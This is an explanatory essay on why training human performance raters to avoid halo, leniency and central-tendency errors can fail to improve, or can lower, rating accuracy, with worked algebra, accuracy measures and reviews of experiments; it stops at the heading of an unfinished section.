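# Why training raters to avoid halo and leniency can lower rating accuracy

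## What rater error training teaches, and how accuracy is scored

Rater error training is a short course for people who score the work of others, such as supervisors who appraise employees or interviewers who judge job applicants. The trainer describes suspicious patterns in ratings, such as giving one person almost the same mark on everything or giving everybody high marks, and asks trainees to avoid them. Psychologists have run these courses since the 1940s, because employers rely on ratings when they promote and select people, and raters disagree a good deal. The training is meant to make ratings more accurate by removing these patterns, but for decades hardly anyone checked whether it did. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counted only three published studies of the training before 1981 that had measured accuracy. Accuracy did not reliably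 improve in any of them, and in one it fell.

### Halo, leniency and central tendency

In this literature, the person or thing being rated is the *ratee*, and each separate quality scored is a *dimension*. Suppose three raters each score the same three managers from 1 to 7 on three dimensions: how well the manager structures an interview, builds rapport and resolves conflict. Each cell below lists the three scores in that order.

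| Pattern | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C | Mean of all nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| Leniency | 7, 5, 6 | 5, 7, 6 | 6, 7, 5 | 6.0 |
| Central tendency | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 |

The rater in the top row distinguishes between managers but gives each manager similar scores on every dimension. *Halo* is this closeness of scores across dimensions, or the high correlation between dimensions that comes with it. *Leniency* means ratings that are high on average (the opposite is severity), and the rater in the middle row averages two points above the middle of the scale. *Central tendency* means ratings that bunch near the middle, and the rater in the bottom row gives no score below 3 or above 5.

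The table doesn't show that any of these raters made a mistake. If manager B was poor at all three things, then 2, 2, 1 is correct, and an employer who hires well may have staff who deserve an average of 6. Later writers therefore distinguish *true halo*, which is present in the work itself, from *illusory halo*, which the rater adds.

Researchers also disagreed about how to measure the patterns. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found four different indices of halo in more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977. Some researchers computed the correlations between dimensions. Some ran a factor analysis and treated a small number of factors as a sign of halo. Others used the standard deviation of one ratee's scores across the dimensions, where a small value means a lot of halo, and others used a term from an analysis of variance. The usual index of leniency was the gap between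 the average rating and the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that average performance sits at the midpoint, but Saal and colleagues point out that employers select and train people to perform above it. They also warned against treating central tendency and *restriction of range* as synonyms, because a rater who gives everyone a 6 or a 7 fails to separate the ratees without rating them near the middle of the scale.

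Researchers can compute all of these indices without knowing how good the work was. This made the indices convenient, but it also caused much of the later trouble.

### From Thorndike to the 1975 workshop

In 1915, the American educational psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how two large industrial corporations rated their employees. Estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and to a similar degree. Army ratings showed the same pattern. In one set, eight raters scored officers on both general ability as an officer and flying ability. The two scores correlated .67 on average, where Thorndike expected no more than about .25. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) inferred that raters think of a person as rather good or rather inferior in general and let that feeling colour each separate judgment.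 The size of this "error" depends on the .25 figure, which was Thorndike's own estimate of how closely the two abilities are related.

Other researchers added to the list of errors. According to Saal and colleagues, Kingsbury described high and low raters and a "fear of making distinctions" in 1922, Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, and Guilford gave the most systematic treatment of the errors in his 1954 textbook *Psychometric Methods*.

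In an early attempt to train these errors away, Bittner (1948) discussed the definitions of halo and leniency with trainees and then told them not to commit either. Just telling raters about a problem proved to have little effect. Levine and Butler (1952) worked with supervisors who overrated employees in the higher job grades and underrated those in the lower ones. A detailed lecture on the problem did not change supervisors' ratings, but those who discussed it and agreed on a common decision did change theirs.

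Later trainers copied a workshop that Latham, Wexley and Pursell described in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (1975). They randomly assigned sixty managers of a large corporation to a nine-hour workshop, a six-hour group discussion or no training. The workshop had four exercises, on the tendency to favour people like oneself, halo, contrast effects (judging a person against the previous one) and first impressions. None covered leniency or central tendency. In the halo exercise, trainees watched a tape of a manager so impressed by a candidate's irrelevant background that he also thought well of the candidate's dubious qualifications. The trainees wrote down how they would rate the candidate and how they thought the manager would, then compared their answers.

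Six months later all sixty managers took a test. To measure halo, half of each group read a folder of very favourable information about a candidate and half read a folder of very unfavourable information. Neither folder mentioned education. Everybody then watched a tape of the candidate answering questions about education and rated the answers. Untrained managers gave 8.4 on a nine-point scale after the favourable folder and 6.8 after the unfavourable one. Managers from the workshop gave 8.5 and 8.1.

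Latham and colleagues concluded that the workshop group committed none of the four errors, which is a little generous with ten people per cell. Workshop managers still rated a candidate with a typical middle-class background a full point higher than the same candidate with a disadvantaged one (4.7 against 3.7), though the gap did not reach significance. In the untrained group, the gap was 2.5 points. The design is still good. The same candidate should get the same score whichever folder came first, so a gap between the two halves is bias whatever the candidate deserves. But the test cannot show whether 8 was the right mark, since a group that gave every candidate an 8 would also have shown no errors.

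### Inside a training session

In a 1983 master's thesis at Michigan State University, *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos used the main elements of the Latham workshop, added leniency and central tendency, and included the trainer's script in an appendix. Each session lasted about an hour and a half and had twelve to fifteen undergraduates.

The trainer first defines a rating error as any systematic fault in judgment that occurs when one person appraises another. The trainer then introduces a five-minute videotape of a manager interviewing a difficult subordinate, telling the trainees that the manager is "a very good interviewer". The trainees watch without taking notes, then have about five minutes to score the manager on the rating scales. While they do this, the trainer writes their names on a flipchart, then collects the sheets and copies each person's ratings next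 to their name for the whole group to see.

Next the trainer looks for someone whose ratings are high, or low, on every scale and asks why. Pulakos expects the trainee either to mention one or two things the manager did or to say that the trainer had called the manager effective. The trainer then asks someone with uneven ratings, who will probably mention both strengths and weaknesses. After defining halo, the trainer tells the group that those who rated the manager high because of the introduction "committed halo error", as did those who let one or two characteristics decide all their ratings. The trainer adds that people "are not typically all good or all bad", so raters should try not to form a general impression. The group then proposes remedies, and the trainer makes sure these include ignoring what others have said about the ratee and deliberately looking for both positives and negatives.

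Next, trainees whose marks cluster at 3, 4 and 5 explain their reasons, and the trainer attributes the pattern to fear of the extreme ends of the scale. The trainer then uses a second tape, showing a new manager with the same subordinate, to bring up contrast errors and then leniency. The trainer tells trainees who gave both managers high marks that they may be too lenient in general, and those who gave both low marks that they may be too harsh. This diagnosis is based on only two ratees. The trainees then rate six more tapes, keeping the errors in mind.

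Throughout the session, the trainer has a list of the correct scores for both managers but is instructed to use them only to steer the discussion and not to mention them, so trainees don't find out how accurate their ratings were. The first manager's scores suit the lesson because they vary, with 3.31 for structuring the interview and 3.69 for rapport, but 5.69, 6.08 and 5.77 for resolving conflict, developing the subordinate and motivating him. The second manager's five scores all lie between 1.50 and 2.79, so a trainee who rated him low on everything was about right, and one who followed the lesson and looked for positives was probably further off.

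Pulakos compared this session with *training on the standards*, which teaches raters what each dimension means and what poor, average and good work looks like on it. Its best-known form is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. In it, raters practise on examples until they share one standard.

### The assumption behind the training

Such training makes sense if raters who show less halo and leniency are also more accurate. Pulakos found this assumption common among researchers who had succeeded in reducing the errors, including Latham and colleagues, Bernardin and Walter (1977), Bernardin (1978) and Ivancevich (1979). Bernardin and Walter found less halo and leniency among students trained before they observed anything, and Ivancevich reduced the errors in an industrial setting. But none of the four studies compared the ratings with scores for what the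 ratees deserved. Bernardin acknowledged this in a passage quoted by Stamoulis, writing that "we can only assume" that ratings with less measured error are more valid. A 1978 review by Spool nevertheless concluded that training raters to minimise errors can improve the accuracy of observation.

I suspect that the word "error" did much of the persuading.

The studies measured rater errors by how widely scores spread and how high they averaged, rather than by how far each score was from the correct one. Scores can therefore show fewer errors without becoming more accurate. When Pulakos measured both halo and accuracy, error training had reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged. Teaching material still pairs the two goals. For example, HOOU's *Goals of Rater Error Training (RET)*, a page from an online course, lists avoiding rater errors and increasing rating accuracy next to each other.

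### Where the true scores come from

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs a *true score* to compare ratings with, and one is seldom available in real workplaces. Walter Borman, an industrial psychologist, got around this by staging performances whose quality he could control. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977) describes videotapes of people at work in two jobs. Pulakos used Borman's tapes of a manager with a problem subordinate and explains how Borman made them.

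Five judges who knew the job estimated how strongly each pair of seven dimensions varies together among managers. Borman turned their average estimates into correlations, set each dimension's mean at 4.0 and standard deviation at 1.5, and generated score profiles for eight imaginary managers. One profile, for instance, had 6.0 for structuring the interview but 3.5 for developing the subordinate. Eight scripts, each lasting five to nine minutes on tape, followed the profiles as closely as possible. Eight actors played the managers, and the same actor played the subordinate in every tape.

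Actors do not always perform a script as intended, so fourteen experts rated the finished performances. Seven were graduate students in psychology and seven were practising industrial psychologists. They studied the scripts and the scales beforehand, so they were much better informed than ordinary raters. Their agreement on each dimension, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement), ranged from .91 to .98, with a median of .97. The median correlation between their mean ratings and the intended profiles was .93. Borman used the experts' mean ratings as the true scores.

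This criterion is about as good as any the field has, but it is only a careful consensus. Borman (1978), in *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings*, reported agreement "far from perfect" even among raters who knew the jobs very well and had ample opportunity to observe. The design of the tapes also determines how much true halo they contain and how much the good and bad managers differ. An actual office might have more or less of either.

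Borman had 146 college students rate the tapes. Students who were accurate on some tapes tended to be accurate on others for the same job, but their accuracy carried over only moderately to the other job (an intraclass correlation of .46). Halo and a narrow range of scores were reasonably consistent across the two jobs, but leniency was not. Such consistency is expected of a *response set*, a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever is on the tape.

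### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers usually score a rater on one dimension at a time. Let $x_i$ be the rater's score for ratee $i$, $t_i$ the true score, and $n$ the number of ratees. *Distance accuracy* is the average absolute gap:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - t_i|$$

A smaller $D$ is better. *Correlational accuracy* is the ordinary correlation between the rater's scores and the true scores across ratees:

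$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(t_i-\bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

Here a higher value is better. Take three ratees and three raters:

| | True score | Rater P | Rater Q | Rater R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratee 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ratee 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratee 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance $D$ | | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Correlation $r$ | | 1.00 | .87 | undefined |

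P's scores are two points too high on average, but they are evenly spaced and put the ratees in the right order, so the correlation is perfect. Q does not separate ratees 2 and 3, but is closer than P to the true scores for ratees 1 and 2 and no further away for ratee 3. R gives everyone a 4, so no correlation can be computed, but R's scores are still closer to the true scores than P's overall. Which rater is better depends on the use. P is a good choice for picking the best of three candidates, but a poor one for deciding who falls below a pass mark of 5.

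In practice the two measures mostly agree. They correlated at −.79 across the 108 raters in Pulakos's study, and the sign is negative because small distances go with high correlations. True scores also make it possible to measure leniency as a real error. Pulakos subtracted the true mean from the rater's mean, which would give +2 for P. She measured halo both by the spread of each ratee's scores across dimensions, which doesn't use the true scores, and by comparing the correlations between dimensions in the ratings with those in the true scores.

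### Cronbach's four components

A finer breakdown comes from Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois who was working on a different problem, how well one person can predict another's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, complained that a single accuracy score mixes several abilities, and showed that the squared error splits exactly into four parts. Carried over to ratings, they are:

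- *Elevation*: how far the rater's overall average lies from the true overall average.
- *Differential elevation*: errors about which ratees are better or worse overall.
- *Stereotype accuracy*: errors about which dimensions the group as a whole does well or badly on.
- *Differential accuracy*: errors about which ratee is strong or weak on which dimension, once the other three are out of the way.

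A rater who added one point to every true score would make only an elevation error. A rater who gave each ratee their true average score on every dimension would show as much halo as the scale allows, but would make no error on elevation or differential elevation. All of that rater's error would be in the other two components.

Borman and Pulakos call their within-dimension correlation "differential accuracy", a term from Cronbach, but unlike him they do not first subtract each ratee's overall level. Their measure therefore also gives raters credit for knowing which ratees are good overall, which Cronbach would have counted under differential elevation.

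## Theory: why accurate ratings can look like halo or leniency

Unlike Cronbach's components, the usual indices of halo, leniency and central tendency don't use true scores. Each index therefore mixes the rater's errors with real features of the work, and nobody can separate the two from one rater's scores alone.

### True and illusory halo

The idea that some halo is valid goes back at least to Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939). Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, introduced the terms "true" and "illusory" halo. True halo is the average correlation between true scores on different dimensions. Lecturers who prepare thoroughly usually also know the material, so accurate ratings of preparation and knowledge will be correlated. According to Tallarigo's *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes* (1988), Cooper and Borman both expected true halo to be fairly high in ratings of work, because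 the parts of one job resemble each other more than personality traits do.

Raters can add halo in several ways. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list a general impression that influences every judgment, a single conspicuous feature (neat handwriting, a strong voice) that does the same, and a failure to keep the meanings of the dimensions apart. Raters also have beliefs about which qualities go together, and may remember a clear speaker as well organised because they expect clear speakers to be so. Cooper tested this last possibility on Borman's tapes. The correlations among the rated dimensions matched people's beliefs about which dimensions are similar (a correlation of .55), but matched the correlations among the true scores much better (.89). However, the raters scored each tape straight after watching it, and Tallarigo suggests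 that preconceptions matter more once memory has faded.

Unless the dimensions are completely unrelated in reality, the correlation between their ratings combines the true correlation with whatever the rater's errors and habits contribute. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) describe the problem in roughly these terms in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*.

### The same index with different amounts of error

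Some simple algebra shows how bad the mixture can be. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate from data.

Let the true score of ratee $i$ on dimension $j$ be the sum of a general part $g_i$ (how good the ratee is overall) and a part $s_{ij}$ that is specific to the dimension. The rater adds an illusory impression $h_i$, which is the same on every dimension, and some noise $e_{ij}$:

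$$t_{ij} = g_i + s_{ij} \qquad\qquad x_{ij} = g_i + s_{ij} + h_i + e_{ij}$$

Suppose that the four parts vary independently, that each averages zero (so scores are distances from the middle of the scale), and that every dimension has the same variances. Two dimensions of one ratee have only $g$ and $h$ in common, so the correlation between them across ratees is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{var} g + \operatorname{var} h}{\operatorname{var} g + \operatorname{var} s + \operatorname{var} h + \operatorname{var} e}$$

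The rater's error on any score is $h + e$, so the mean squared error is $\operatorname{var} h + \operatorname{var} e$.

Increasing $\operatorname{var} g$ or $\operatorname{var} h$ by the same amount raises the correlation equally, but only $\operatorname{var} h$ is error. The table shows one rater, then three separate changes to that starting case.

| | var g | var s | var h | var e | Correlation between dimensions | Mean squared error |
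|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .5 | .5 | .3 | .2 | .53 | .5 |
| Rater drops the illusory impression | .5 | .5 | 0 | .2 | .42 | .2 |
| Rater keeps the impression and becomes noisier | .5 | .5 | .3 | .6 | .42 | .9 |
| Same rater, but the ratees differ less in general quality | .2 | .5 | .3 | .2 | .42 | .5 |

Each change lowers measured halo from .53 to .42. Dropping the illusory impression cuts the error by more than half, while noisier ratings nearly double it. With the more uniform group of ratees, the rater behaves the same way and the error does not change.

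An experimenter could avoid the last problem by having trained and untrained raters watch the same tapes. Then $g$ and $s$ are the same for both groups, and any difference in the correlation must come from the raters. But that difference could come from less $h$ or more $e$, which have opposite effects on accuracy. Training can also push the correlation below its true value. The true correlation in the first three rows is .50, so .42 is too low, even for the rater with no illusory impression.

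The formula can be rearranged to show when this happens. Write $T$ for the variance of the true scores ($\operatorname{var} g + \operatorname{var} s$) and $D$ for the variance of the errors ($\operatorname{var} h + \operatorname{var} e$). Then

$$r = \frac{T\, r_{\text{true}} + D\, r_{\text{error}}}{T + D}$$

where $r_{\text{true}} = \operatorname{var} g / T$ is the correlation between dimensions in the true scores and $r_{\text{error}} = \operatorname{var} h / D$ is the correlation between dimensions in the rater's errors. The observed correlation is a weighted average of the two. For the starting rater they are .50 and .60, with weights 1 and .5, which gives .53. Ratings show too much halo only if the rater's errors hang together more tightly than the true scores do. A rater with $\operatorname{var} h = \operatorname{var} e = 1$ would have four times the starting rater's squared error and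 a correlation of exactly .50, which matches the truth perfectly.

### Raters who separate the dimensions too much

In some experiments, ratings correlate less with one another than the true scores do, which researchers call negative halo error. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe reanalysed two such data sets in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (1990). The results supported their hypothesis that negative halo error can appear when raters commit ordinary halo but are also inaccurate in other ways, so that both $h$ and $e$ are present in the algebra.

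Tallarigo showed 293 people, nearly all of them psychology undergraduates, four taped lectures each, and they rated each lecturer on eight dimensions, either immediately or up to a week later. Their ratings of different dimensions correlated at about .80 or more, while expert scores for the same lectures correlated at about .95. The usual interpretation of the raters' high correlations would be that they had failed to tell the dimensions apart, but 88% of them had separated the dimensions too much.

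I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentage, because each student's correlations are based on only four lecturers. The experts who supplied the true scores may also have had some halo, a risk Eckes and Jin raise about expert ratings generally. If so, .95 is too high. Still, we can learn little from an observed correlation of .80 without knowing the true correlation.

In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds manipulated true halo and found that raters overestimated the correlation between dimensions only when the true correlation was small. The algebra implies a similar pattern. The starting rater's errors correlate at .60, so that rater will overstate any true correlation below .60 and understate any above it.

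They also found that true halo had only a small effect on the ratings. The algebra fits this finding less well, since it predicts that raising the true correlation from .10 to .90 would raise the starting rater's observed correlation from .27 to .80. The assumption of independent parts isn't obviously to blame, because Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between true halo and the influence of raters' general impressions. *Under What Conditions Are Observed Intercorrelations Greater Or Smaller Than True Intercorrelations?* (1989) reports a further experiment with 145 raters, in which true halo had a significant effect and beliefs about which dimensions are similar did not, but the researchers thought neither was an adequate explanation. Real raters are therefore more complicated than a sum of four terms,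 but adding complications wouldn't make the correlation easier to interpret.

### Halo in one ratee's scores

The other common index of halo, the spread of one ratee's scores across the dimensions, has the same problem. Saal and colleagues point out that a ratee who is uniformly good or uniformly poor produces the same small spread as a rater with a halo problem. Here is one ratee with two possible raters:

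| | Scores on five dimensions | Mean | Standard deviation | Average gap from true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 6, 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.6 | .49 | |
| Honest rater | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.8 | .40 | .2 |
| Rater who spreads scores | 7, 5, 6, 4, 6 | 5.6 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

The second rater shows far less halo on this index. Their mean also equals the true mean, so they would look better on a check for leniency. But all five of the second rater's scores are wrong. A ratee who used these scores as feedback would work hardest on the fourth dimension, which is one of their strengths, and ignore the third and fifth, which are their weakest.

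The two halo indices can also give opposite results. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One kind showed less halo when measured by the correlations between dimensions, while the other showed less when measured by the spread of each ratee's scores, and a factor analysis found no difference. One reason this can happen is that a rater who doubles every score's distance from the middle of the scale doubles the spread but does not change the correlations.

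### General impressions carry information

Pulakos's script for trainees included an instruction to try not to form a general impression. In the algebra, the rater's general impression of a ratee is $g + h$, and the rater cannot tell how much of it is $g$. A rater who suppresses the whole impression reports only $s + e$. The correlation between dimensions then falls to zero, so halo appears to be gone, but the mean squared error rises from .5 to .7 because the rater has also discarded $g$, which is real information about who is good.

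Murphy made the same objection to a statistical remedy in *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* (1982). Landy and colleagues had proposed removing halo by partialling out an overall evaluation, which means subtracting from the specific ratings whatever that evaluation predicts. Murphy argued that this inevitably removes some true score variance too. The correction makes sense only if specific ratings should be unrelated to overall performance, and there is no reason to think they should be.

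A rater can even be more accurate by producing more halo than the work contains. Suppose a rater has no illusory impression but has seen each ratee only briefly, so that the noise variance is .6. There are five dimensions, and the true scores vary as before. If the rater writes down exactly what they saw, the dimensions correlate at .31 and the mean squared error is .60. If they instead move every score halfway towards that ratee's average over the five dimensions, the correlation rises to .71, well above the true .50, but the error falls to .34. This works because an average of five noisy observations is more reliable than any one of them. Cooper similarly suggested that some raters use their beliefs about which qualities go together as a heuristic and are more accurate as a result.

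Moving the scores halfway helps only when the rater's observations of the ratee are noisy enough. If the noise variance were only .1, it would raise the error from .10 to .14. In *Is halo helpful?*, Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003) tested directly whether halo improves accuracy. They randomly assigned 160 people to a condition that induced halo or a control condition, and everyone rated taped performances a day later. Inducing halo had no significant effect on accuracy, despite what they describe as high statistical power. They suggest that any benefit may be limited to halo that arises naturally. That is possible, but it leaves the benefit without experimental support.

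### The call for a moratorium

By 1992, Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, could write that researchers had no agreed conceptual definition of halo. A year later Murphy, Jako and Anhalt attacked the definition that had dominated most of the century. On their account it made four claims:

- Halo error is common.
- It is a rater error, with true and illusory components.
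- It inflates the correlations between dimensions, because a general evaluation influences specific judgments.
- It has bad consequences, so people should avoid it or remove it.

They concluded from their review of the research that all of these were wrong or problematic. The experiments above already cast doubt on the claim that halo inflates correlations. To test whether halo is a fault of the rater, Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, checked whether the same people commit it repeatedly. The average stability of a rater's halo error was .20 when the ratees' behaviour changed and .18 when both the ratees and their behaviour changed. It was moderately stable only when raters saw the same performances again.

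That is hard to reconcile with Borman's finding that halo was reasonably consistent across two jobs. This may be partly because Borman's raters all watched the same tapes, so they all rated the same people. But if Murphy and Anhalt are right, a trainer who tells a rater that they are prone to halo error will often be wrong about how they rate the next group.

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt proposed a moratorium on halo indices as dependent measures in applied research, because nobody had resolved the confounding of true and illusory halo and because the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. Psychologists can still study halo by using staged tapes and expert scores, or by changing only the irrelevant information, as Latham and colleagues did with their two folders. The moratorium is aimed at, for example, a company that trains its managers, sees the correlations between dimensions fall,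 and announces that the ratings have improved. In most field settings, they wrote, it is "impossible to separate true from illusory halo".

### Leniency when most of the work is good

The same kind of algebra applies to the usual leniency index, the rater's mean minus the midpoint. Let $\bar{t}$ be the true mean of the ratees, $m$ the midpoint, and $c$ the amount by which the rater is really too generous on average. Then

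$$\bar{x} - m = (\bar{t} - m) + c$$

The term in brackets depends only on the ratees. It would be large in an example from Saal and colleagues, in which someone rates weight lifters on strength.

Selection raises $\bar{t}$ considerably. Suppose applicants for a job would average 4 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the employer hires the top fifth on a test that correlates .5 with later performance. The average hire would then score about 5.05, so a perfectly accurate rater would appear more than a point too lenient, even before the employer had fired or trained anyone. The distribution of performance can also be skewed, with most people near the top and a short tail of poor performers, and the rating scale can add to the skew because it stops at 7.

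Suppose three raters score five employees who are left after such a process. Rater A is honest. Raters B and C have learned that high averages are suspicious, so B takes one point off every score and C adjusts individual scores until the average is 4.

| | True score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Employee 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Employee 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
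| Employee 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Average gap from true scores | | .2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Correlation with true scores | | .87 | .87 | .76 |

C is the best rater on the leniency index and A the worst, but the order is reversed for distance accuracy. B deducts the same amount from every score, which makes them all too low but doesn't change correlational accuracy, so B would still pick the right people for promotion. C also gets the order wrong, ranking the best employee below the first employee.

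This happened among Tallarigo's raters. On average they were neither lenient nor severe relative to the midpoint of the scale, but most were too severe relative to the true scores. Using the true scores instead of the midpoint reduced the share who counted as lenient from about half to about a quarter. He adds that true performance is likely to be high and vary little wherever a workforce has been through demanding selection.

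### Central tendency when the work really is average

Central tendency works in much the same way, but it concerns the spread of scores across ratees instead of the mean. If the true score and the error in a rating are independent, the variance of the ratings on a dimension is the true variance plus the error variance. Ratings can therefore spread out because the ratees really differ or because the rater is guessing.

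Suppose that ratees' true scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of .5. A lazy rater who gives everybody a 4 has a root mean squared error of .5. Another rater knows exactly how good everyone is but has learned to use the whole scale, and so triples each person's distance from 4. This rater's scores have a respectable standard deviation of 1.5, but their root mean squared error is 1.0, twice the lazy rater's.

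Spreading scores out can be useful, however. A rater who exaggerates small but real differences still ranks the ratees correctly, whereas a lazy rater who gives everyone the same score provides no basis for choosing between them. If the employer only needs a ranking, the exaggeration does no harm, and on a whole-number scale it can preserve distinctions that rounding would erase. It does harm when someone reads a 1 as "this person does poor work", or when the rater cannot see the differences and invents them.

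### How much of the halo is illusory

Whether error training lowers accuracy depends on how much illusory halo the raters had to begin with and on what they change in response to the training.

Some of the halo in workplace ratings seems to be true, because people who do one part of a job well tend to do the other parts well too. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies that reported correlations between dimensions. They found that a general factor remained after they controlled for halo error and three other sources of measurement error.

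But the part that belongs to individual raters looks very large. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2010) reports two estimates of the share of rating variance that is common to all of one rater's scores but not shared with other raters. One is 72%, and the other is an average of 58% over two large samples. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (2024) reports that in the research behind the 58% figure, only 21% to 25% of the variance was due to the person being rated. If those shares carried over to the algebra, $h$ would outweigh $g$ by more than two to one, and removing $h$ would help enormously. Some of $h$ may not be error, though, because two raters may see different sides of the same person. Hoffman and colleagues add that these effects seem to persist despite a variety of interventions designed to reduce them.

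The estimates require several raters for each ratee, because one rater's scores can't separate the parts. With the starting numbers, scores by two different raters on two different dimensions have a covariance of .5, which is $\operatorname{var} g$. Scores by two raters on the same dimension have a covariance of 1.0, which is $\operatorname{var} g + \operatorname{var} s$. Scores by one rater on two dimensions have a covariance of .8, which is $\operatorname{var} g + \operatorname{var} h$. Subtraction recovers all four parts. This works only if the raters' illusory impressions are independent of each other. If a candidate's accent or good looks sway both raters in the same direction, that bias is included in the estimate of $\operatorname{var} g$.

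There are also newer methods that need less data per ratee. Eckes and Jin tried one on two sets of essays from a German language exam. The model separates normal raters from halo raters, who treat all the criteria as equally difficult when other raters find some harder than others. It fitted the scores no better than a standard model without halo. In one set of essays, scored by 12 raters, it identified three who may have been subject to illusory halo. As far as I can tell, it would miss a rater whose impression raised all of one candidate's scores equally, which is the kind of halo in the algebra above. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds another kind of evidence, how long raters took to score.

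Without such data, the algebra still shows when training would work: the fall in $\operatorname{var} h$ has to be larger than the rise in $\operatorname{var} e$ plus whatever the rater loses by suppressing $g$. The starting rater could remove all of the illusory impression and be no more accurate than before if the noise grew from .2 to .5. A rater whose illusory impression had a variance of only .05 could gain almost nothing from the training, and a little extra noise would make that rater less accurate.

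## Experiments: error training compared with no training

A fair test of error training needs raters who took the course, similar raters who did not, and a criterion score for each ratee. Few of the early experiments had all three. The earliest studies covered in Heneman's (1984) doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *The Effects of Rating Format and Rater Training on Performance Rating Accuracy*, are two that Wakeley ran in 1961. In the first, 139 psychology undergraduates watched short videotaped interviews and took a test on the interviewees' beliefs and values before and after training. Six groups heard a very short lecture, and a seventh was the control. Students who heard the lecture on reducing rating errors gained no more than the control group. Two other lectures did help, one on looking for similarities with other people and one that combined all the topics. Heneman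 still concludes that lectures don't make raters more accurate. Wakeley's results hardly support that, but the tests were too unreliable to support much of a conclusion either way.

### A six-minute lecture on halo

Borman (1975), in *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error on Reliability and Validity*, tested much shorter training than the nine-hour workshop of Latham and colleagues. Ninety low- and middle-level managers from a large insurance company rated the hypothetical performance of first-line supervisors on six dimensions, before and after a lecture of five to six minutes. The lecturer described halo, gave examples, and warned the managers not to justify a general impression by rating someone at the same level on every dimension.

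Halo, which Borman measured by the variance of each manager's scores across the dimensions, fell significantly after the lecture. He measured accuracy by correlating the ratings on each dimension with criterion scores. Heneman reports that accuracy rose on two of the six dimensions, while Stamoulis reports no clear trend. Both accounts fit a weak, uneven result. Borman concluded that attempts to reduce errors like halo don't seem to affect the validity of ratings much.

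The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from rating a second time. The criterion is a bigger problem. Borman had no expert scores for this study, and measured accuracy against the average ratings that the same managers gave before the lecture. Averaging over 90 people cancels most individual quirks but keeps any error that most of them share. For example, if most managers overrate a supervisor's planning because he seems likeable, the overrating becomes part of his "true" score, and a manager who applies the lecture and lowers the planning rating looks less accurate. If the lecture did correct a common halo, this design would have tended to hide the gain.

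### The workshop, with expert scores

Borman dealt with both weaknesses in his next experiment. According to Stamoulis, he also criticized the training studies of the 1970s because each measured only a few of the possible errors, so others might have persisted or worsened unnoticed.

Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, randomly assigned 123 college students to ten groups. Five groups took the training and five did not, and each set of five used the same five rating forms, one per group. The students rated actors playing a recruiter or a manager in the staged tapes described earlier, and Borman compared their ratings with the experts' mean ratings.

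Borman adapted about three hours of the Latham workshop for the training, with practice and feedback. Trainees rated a taped performance and discussed their ratings as a group. The trainer then presented ratings that avoided the error in question, explained the reasons for them, and talked about ways to overcome the error. As in Pulakos's sessions, the training taught raters about the error rather than what good performance in the job looks like.

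Training reduced halo significantly, but by different amounts in the two jobs. It did not improve accuracy. The rating form affected both halo and accuracy, though the form that gave the most accurate ratings for one job was not reliably best for the other.

The algebra from the previous section can easily produce this pattern. If training removed the starting rater's whole illusory impression but raised the noise from .2 to .5, the rater would be no more accurate. With $T$ and $D$ as before, the correlation between the rater's scores and the true scores on one dimension is $\sqrt{T/(T+D)}$, or .82 both before and after training, while measured halo would drop from .53 to .33. An experimenter would see a large fall in halo and no change in accuracy, and could not tell from those two results that the training had removed one error and added another.

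The students' halo may instead have been mostly true halo, so they had little error to remove. Borman's results can't show which explanation is correct.

Fay and Latham, who ran a later experiment, suggested instead that Borman's college students weren't motivated to rate accurately. This is possible, but the students changed their ratings enough to produce a significant fall in halo, so they must have paid some attention to the course. It is not obvious why they would make an effort to follow its advice but not to rate accurately.

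### Less accurate than the untrained

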